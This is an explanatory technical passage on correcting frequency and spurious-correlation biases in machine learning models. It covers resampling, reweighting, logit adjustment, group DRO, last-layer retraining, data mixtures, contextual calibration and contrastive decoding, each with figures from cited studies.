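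*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on two versions of the Waterbirds image dataset. Accuracy was 64.9% when 5% of the birds appeared against an unusual background and 46.4% when none did. The few exceptions therefore improved accuracy considerably but were far from enough to remove the bias.

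Adding 1,000 copies of a statement to a training set also makes the set larger and everything else in it relatively rarer, so a careful experiment adds the same amount of unrelated text to the comparison set. Exact copies may have a different effect from 1,000 sentences that express the fact in different ways. Researchers also need to train several models on each set, because a different random seed can change a small model's bias scores considerably.

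Fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute than training one from scratch. *TRAK* (2023) uses a test in which researchers fine-tune a language model on a collection of abstracts and note which facts it gets right only afterwards. This shows that the model learned those facts from the collection as a whole. To find out which abstract it learned a fact from, or how many mentions it needed, researchers would have to vary the abstracts separately.

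Pretraining a leading model twice would be extremely expensive, so most of these experiments use small models or fine-tuning. They can show that a change in training frequency can produce a bias, but a particular error in a commercial chatbot may still have another cause.

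## Correcting the biases in training and at answer time

Developers can correct a frequency bias by changing the training data, the loss, the finished model or how the model produces an answer. All these methods weaken the influence of whatever was common in training. This helps when new cases come in different proportions from the training data, when the model ignores good evidence, or when mistakes on rare cases do more harm. In other situations, favoring the common answer is justified, and a correction adds errors.

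### Resampling and reweighting

Resampling changes the number of training examples in each class. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 patients in a training set have a certain disease. Random undersampling discards healthy patients until only 100 are left. Random oversampling copies sick patients until there are 1,900. SMOTE creates artificial sick patients. It takes a real sick patient, finds the five other sick patients most similar to them, and creates a new patient at a random point between the first and one of the five. If the two are 50 and 60 years old, the new patient might be 54, with every other measurement also four tenths of the way from the first patient's value to the second's.

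Undersampling discards useful data, and oversampling can lead the model to memorise a few patients that it sees repeatedly. SMOTE can produce impossible patients, such as one with a value of 0.4 for pregnancy, where only 0 and 1 are valid.

Reweighting keeps the data as it is and multiplies the loss on each example by the inverse of its class's share:

$$\text{weighted loss} = \frac{1}{P(y)}\,\big(-\log p(y \mid x)\big)$$

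If a rare class makes up 5% of the data and a common one makes up the rest, reweighting them to have equal total weight makes each rare example count 19 times as much as a common one. On average, this has the same effect as oversampling. But a large network can often fit every training example almost perfectly, so the loss on rare examples stays close to zero even when multiplied by 19. Menon and colleagues point out that reweighting then has very little effect.

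### Logit adjustment

Adding 2.94 to the rare class's logit, as in the earlier example of a 5% class, is a logit adjustment. In general, the classifier picks the class with the highest value of

$$s_y(x) - \tau \log \pi_y$$

where *s* is the logit, π is the class's share of the training data, and τ is a factor, normally about 1, that makes up for badly calibrated probabilities. This needs no retraining. Menon and colleagues also put the correction into the loss:

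$$\text{loss} = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{y' \neq y} \Big(\frac{\pi_{y'}}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau} e^{\,s_{y'}(x) - s_y(x)}\Big]$$

In the two-class example, the ratio in brackets is 19 for a rare example and 1/19 for a common one. For a rare example, the correct class's logit must therefore exceed the other class's by an extra 2.94 to reach the same loss as without the correction. The model learns to produce this larger gap, and after training the classifier picks the class with the highest logit.

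Using both versions together would correct twice. The rare case whose probability should rise from 34% to 91% would end up at 99.5%.

Menon and colleagues tested both versions on four sets of photographs with classes of uneven size. The table gives the balanced error (the average of the classes' error rates) for τ = 1.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Logits adjusted afterwards | Adjusted loss |
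|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, made uneven | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100, made uneven | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet, made uneven | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

Most of the improvement came from adjusting the model after training, so part of the original error was due to the model favoring common classes. But most of the error remained, because adjusting by a constant can't make up for what a model failed to learn from too few examples.

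The method also assumes that each class looks the same in new data as in training. According to *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023), this is doubtful for rare classes. If a model has seen five photographs of a rare bird, all showing it perched, it may not recognise the bird in flight, no matter how much the logit for that class is raised.

Another assumption is that the model's bias toward each class matches that class's share of the data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead estimates the bias from the average probability the model assigns to each class. Applying this correction to a dozen existing results improved accuracy by 0.22 to 1.67 points.

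Logit adjustment that treats the classes as equal overcorrects when they are unequal in use. Adjusting to their real proportions avoids this. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes how to replace the training prior with any other if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the 5% disease now affects 20% of a clinic's patients. The prior odds rise from 5/95 to 20/80, so the predicted probability of 34% becomes 71%. Treating the classes as equal would have given 91%.

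### What balancing does to risk estimates

A doctor often needs a probability more than a yes or no, and balancing the classes distorts the probabilities a model predicts. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues showed this in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), using records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. They predicted malignancy from the woman's age and two features of the tumour, using logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

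The training set had 518 malignant tumours and 2,177 benign ones. Balancing the classes should multiply a model's predicted odds of malignancy by 2,177/518, or 4.2, so the model would give a woman whose real risk is 20% a risk of 51%. On new patients, the balanced models' odds were 3.7 to 4.5 times too high on average, while the ordinary models' odds were about right.

Balancing did not make the models any better at ranking patients by risk. Their AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without it.

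The usual reason for balancing training data is that a model with a cutoff of 50% misses too many rare cases. At that cutoff, the models trained without balancing detected about 30% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Lowering their cutoff to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training set, worked about as well as balancing. Both approaches detected 69% to 75% of the malignant tumours and cleared 74% to 78% of the benign ones. Lowering the cutoff also did not change the models' predicted probabilities.

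Accurate probabilities matter because the cutoff for treatment reflects how much harm each kind of mistake does. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. If a model's odds are 4.2 times too high, patients it rates at 10% have a true risk of about 2.6%, and treating them means about 38 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. At cutoffs of 30% or more, using the balanced models was worse than treating nobody.

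Recalibration can undo most of this damage. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues took each balanced model's risk estimate and fitted a single number *a* on the original, unbalanced data:

$$\log(\text{corrected odds}) = a + \log(\text{estimated odds})$$

In simulations where 1% of patients had the disease, the balanced models' odds were typically at least 90 times too high. After recalibration, the odds were nearly always right on average. However, recalibrating with a single constant cannot fix estimates that are too extreme at both ends, which SMOTE in particular produced. Balancing and then recalibrating is pointless unless balancing improves how the model ranks patients by risk, and in these simulations it did not.

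*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, with eight types of model, including neural networks and methods based on decision trees. AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080.

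In one of their examples, a survey where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, oversampling left one model's AUC at 0.83 but raised its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. That is worse than the 0.038 it would have scored by predicting a 4% risk for everyone.

The one clear exception was predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, perhaps because the data set was so large (3.7 million readings) that discarding most of it did little harm. The Brier score still worsened, from 0.016 to 0.118. Recalibration might have kept the better ranking and repaired the probabilities, but Andersen and colleagues did not investigate it thoroughly. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* also describes clinical studies with mixed results, including one in which resampling improved the ranking for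 some algorithms but often made them overpredict.

For risk models like these, then, it is usually better to train on the original data and adjust the cutoff. The case for balancing the data is stronger for large networks, which can be slow to learn a rare class.

### Balancing groups

Countering a shortcut such as the background in Waterbirds by balancing the data requires balancing the combinations of bird and background. Balancing only the classes does not remove the shortcut.

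Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, balanced the groups in two ways, so that the background in Waterbirds no longer predicts the bird. One method discards pictures until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 56 pictures in each of the four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795. The other keeps all the pictures but draws from each group equally often, so each picture of a waterbird on land comes up about 62 times as often as each picture of a landbird on land.

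Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, doesn't fix the weights in advance. Sagawa and colleagues designed it to minimise the loss on whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\text{model}} \; \max_{g} \; (\text{average loss on group } g)$$

Every group starts with the same weight. At each step, the algorithm measures the loss on examples from a group, multiplies that group's weight by *e* to the power of the loss times a small step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to one. It then updates the model, with each example counting in proportion to its group's weight. If the step size is 0.1 and two groups have steady losses of 3 and 0.1, the first group has 18 times the weight of the second after ten rounds. As the model improves on the first group, its loss falls and its weight grows more slowly.

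Group DRO can fail for the same reason as reweighting. Once a network fits all its training data, no group has any loss left to reduce. With standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training had the same worst-group accuracy, 41.1%, on the celebrity portraits of the CelebA data set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training early or heavily penalised large weights, so that the network could not fit all the data. With a heavy penalty, ordinary training fitted the rare groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO.

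Models also do worse on new pictures from small groups than on training pictures from those groups. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. Doubling the best value of *C* overcorrected, improving results for the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

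Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods under the same conditions. The table shows worst-group accuracy on birds, portraits, sentence inference (MultiNLI) and possibly toxic online comments (CivilComments). "Training twice" means training one model briefly, then training a second on data in which the examples the first model got wrong are repeated many times.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
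|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Training twice | no | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Equal classes, by sampling | no | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Equal classes, by discarding | no | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% |
| Equal groups, by sampling | yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Equal groups, by discarding | yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
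| Group DRO | yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Simple group balancing came close to group DRO on every data set except MultiNLI, and discarding data made training about seven times faster. Group DRO's advantage on MultiNLI is probably real, because Sagawa and colleagues had found almost the same score, 77.7%. In their test, sampling the groups equally did slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasized the rarest group.

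The most surprising figure in the table is the 85.5% for ordinary training on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60.0% with standard settings and 63.7% after tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the version that did best on the worst group in a separate validation set. That choice requires group labels, even for methods that don't use them in training. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the methods' mean scores over the four data sets fell by 10 to 24 points. Labels for a small validation set may therefore be more useful than labels for the whole training set. These differences also make scores from different studies hard to compare.

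These methods correct an imbalance in combinations, but they overcorrect when the shortcut would have remained reliable. In Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. That drop would more than double the number of mistakes if future pictures had the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set.

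### Retraining the last layer

Another method needs less computation because it retrains only the last layer of the network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) start with an ordinary network trained on all the data. They freeze every layer except the last, pass a small set of new images, balanced across groups, through the frozen layers, and fit a new last layer to the resulting vectors. For a large image model, this takes minutes on a single chip, and only the small set needs group labels.

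The method depends on the frozen layers having learned to recognise the birds. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. The ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, almost as high as the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced groups. Even for a network trained without any exceptions, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. The networks evidently could recognise the birds, but their last layers gave the background too much weight. Earlier training on a large general collection of photographs must have helped these networks, although the researchers found similar results in some tests without it.

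Retraining the last layer reportedly matched or beat the best methods of the time on standard tests. The retraining should use new pictures. Reusing the training pictures worked significantly worse, probably because the network had already fitted the exceptions among them.

The method works less well if the earlier layers never learned the true feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a simple digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the answer in every training image, they could not recover the vehicle accurately from the network's vectors. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can also detect a useful feature in an early layer and lose it before the last one. They chose features from all the layers before retraining, which significantly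 improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

### Comparing methods across many data sets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of these methods in *Change is Hard*, training over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 data sets of images, text and medical records. They distinguish four problems: a misleading correlation between a cue and a class, a rare attribute, a rare class, and an attribute missing from the training data. The algorithms improved results for the worst-off groups on only some of these problems. A missing attribute is the hardest to fix by balancing, because there are no examples of that group to weight.

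Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model without group labels, and found that picking the one with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well. This makes the methods more practical, because developers nearly always know the classes but often have no group labels.

Their other main finding is that higher worst-group accuracy can come with lower precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a fracture. One model finds 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Another finds 45 and raises 155 false alarms. The second has higher worst-group accuracy (84% against 60%), but only 22.5% of its positive answers are right, compared with 60% of the first model's. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a missed fracture and a false alarm each do.

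### Balancing pretraining data

Nobody can list all the groups in the text that a language model learns from, so developers balance much broader categories by choosing how much of the text comes from each source or language, such as web pages, program code or Russian. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of methods for improving training data, describes these proportions as critical to performance. It reports that technical material and less widely used languages are badly underrepresented in web text. Fine-tuning data similarly has too many examples of popular tasks and too few of complex reasoning.

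A common way to choose each language's share of the training data is to raise its natural share to a power below one and rescale the results. The Common Crawl release described earlier had 6.5 times as much English as Russian. With a power of one half, the training data would contain only 2.5 times as much.

Sampling some languages or subjects more often corrects the imbalance between them, but it adds no new text. If a language makes up 0.1% of the collection and 2% of the training, the model sees each of its documents about 20 times as often as it otherwise would. At some point the model starts to memorise them, and less of the training goes to other text. The best mixture also depends on the model's purpose. When Kim and colleagues selected documents whose words matched seven benchmarks, accuracy rose on those seven but showed no trend on four others.

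Balancing is harder when the bias lies in which things occur together. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin et al., 2024) studied this in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The study separated representation, such as how often men and women appear, from association, such as how often each appears with a particular job. Fine-tuning on balanced data worked well against representation bias but less well against association bias.

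The two need separate treatment. Suppose a collection has 800 pictures of men, 80 of them doctors, and 200 pictures of women, 5 of them doctors. Counting each picture of a woman four times makes men and women equally common, but 10% of the men and 2.5% of the women are still doctors, so the association is unchanged. Removing it means changing the weights of particular combinations of gender and job, as in group balancing. The number of combinations grows very quickly as one adds jobs, ages and settings.

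Balancing tended to make the CLIP models better at classifying images but could make them worse at finding the image that goes with a caption. It can also remove useful information, because some associations in the data are accurate.

### Dividing out the default answer

Users of a finished language model usually can't change its training, but they may be able to correct its answers. Contextual calibration, which Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the content-free prompts described earlier. It divides the probability of each answer to the real question by the probability of the same answer to an empty one:

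$$p_{\text{corrected}}(y) \propto \frac{p(y \mid \text{question})}{p(y \mid \text{empty question})}$$

In the earlier example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 30% on empty questions and 40% on a real one. Dividing each answer's probability on the real question by its probability on empty ones gives 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 for "yes" and 0.60/0.70 = 0.86 for "no". Rescaled to add up to one, these become 61% and 39%, so the answer changes from "no" to "yes". This is the same calculation as logit adjustment, except that the prior comes from the model's behaviour instead of from counts in the training data.

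The method corrects an uneven preference among the possible answers, whatever caused it. If "no" really is right for 70% of the questions users ask, the original 40% may have been accurate, in which case the correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. The method can also correct for a preference the model has only on empty questions, as in Bhatt and Ivanova's four-option tests.

### Contrastive decoding

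An empty question reveals one default for the whole task, but in knowledge overshadowing the default depends on the rest of the prompt. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the rest of the prompt outweighs the word "singer". CoDA, the method Zhang and colleagues designed for this problem, finds the neglected word and increases its influence. It is a form of contrastive decoding, which chooses each word by comparing two sets of probabilities.

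CoDA first hides one word of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it. If hiding "singer" barely changes the predictions, the model is probably neglecting that word. CoDA then scores each possible next word *y* by

$$\log p(y \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(y \mid \text{prompt without the neglected word})$$

Suppose the model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 50% and a real singer 20%. When the word "singer" is hidden, these become 60% and 2%. Including the word therefore multiplies Kim's probability by 0.83 and the singer's by 10, so CoDA chooses the singer.

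In terms of Bayes' rule, this score measures only how strongly the neglected word supports each answer and leaves out the prior, which here comes from the rest of the prompt. CoDA can therefore overcorrect. If a third person's probability rose from 0.7% to 10%, a 14-fold increase, CoDA would choose that person over the singer, even though the model gives the singer twice the probability. To limit such mistakes, CoDA excludes words with less than 1% of the most likely word's probability. It also scores words differently if they are plausible only with the full prompt.

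Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two small 2023 models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b. Their headline figures of 27.9%, 13.1% and 18.3% are the largest gains on each of three tests, measured in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Without CoDA | With CoDA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshadowing (the researchers' own questions) | Mistral | 21.6% | 49.5% | 27.9 |
| MemoTrap (familiar phrases with an unusual ending requested) | Llama | 28.8% | 41.9% | 13.1 |
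| NQ-Swap (passages that contradict a known fact) | Llama | 8.5% | 26.8% | 18.3 |

On other parts of MemoTrap, the gains were between 5.5 and 9.2 points. CoDA also beat all four alternatives, including having the model reason step by step. But in all three results in the table, the models still gave the required answer less than half the time, and CoDA's highest score on any part of the tests was 65%. CoDA is also slower because it has to run the model more than once, and it can't be used with many commercial chatbots because it needs access to the model's probabilities.

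### Supplying evidence and reasoning for longer

Retrieval gives the model stronger evidence without changing its prior. A system searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, which helps most with rare facts that the model never learned well. When Hu and colleagues supplied the profiles of both scientists, the error rates of the models they tested fell to 3.38% or less.

Retrieval helps only if the model uses the retrieved text. NQ-Swap replaces the correct answer in a passage with a different name, and the model is supposed to give the new name. Without CoDA, Llama-2-7b-chat did so only 8.5% of the time. The test required an exact match, so a right answer in the wrong form counted as a failure, but 8.5% is still very low. Newer models are probably much better at this, since those in Hu and colleagues' test used the profiles so well.

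NQ-Swap also shows how retrieval can overcorrect. Its altered passages are false, so a model that keeps the familiar answer is marked wrong even though that answer is true. A system that always follows the retrieved page would score well, but it would also repeat any error or deliberate falsehood it found online. How much weight a passage should get depends on how reliable its source is, as with the witness to the cab accident.

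Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to use evidence that it already has. It greatly reduced some models' errors on Hu and colleagues' questions but barely helped other models, and it raised accuracy on the altered pictures in CounterCount only slightly. On NQ-Swap, step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score from 8.5% to 19.2%, but on overshadowed questions about time it lowered the score from 41.4% to 40.4%.

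These differences make sense if reasoning helps a model use what it knows or has read, but cannot supply a fact it never learned or a detail it failed to see. If a model fails to see that a leg is missing, for example, longer reasoning may just produce a longer argument for the usual number of legs.

Instructions that encourage more careful reasoning can also overcorrect. One made DeepSeek R1 apply constraints that weren't there. Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, makes jokes and stories more varied, but it is less suited to questions with one right answer, where the most typical response is often the best.
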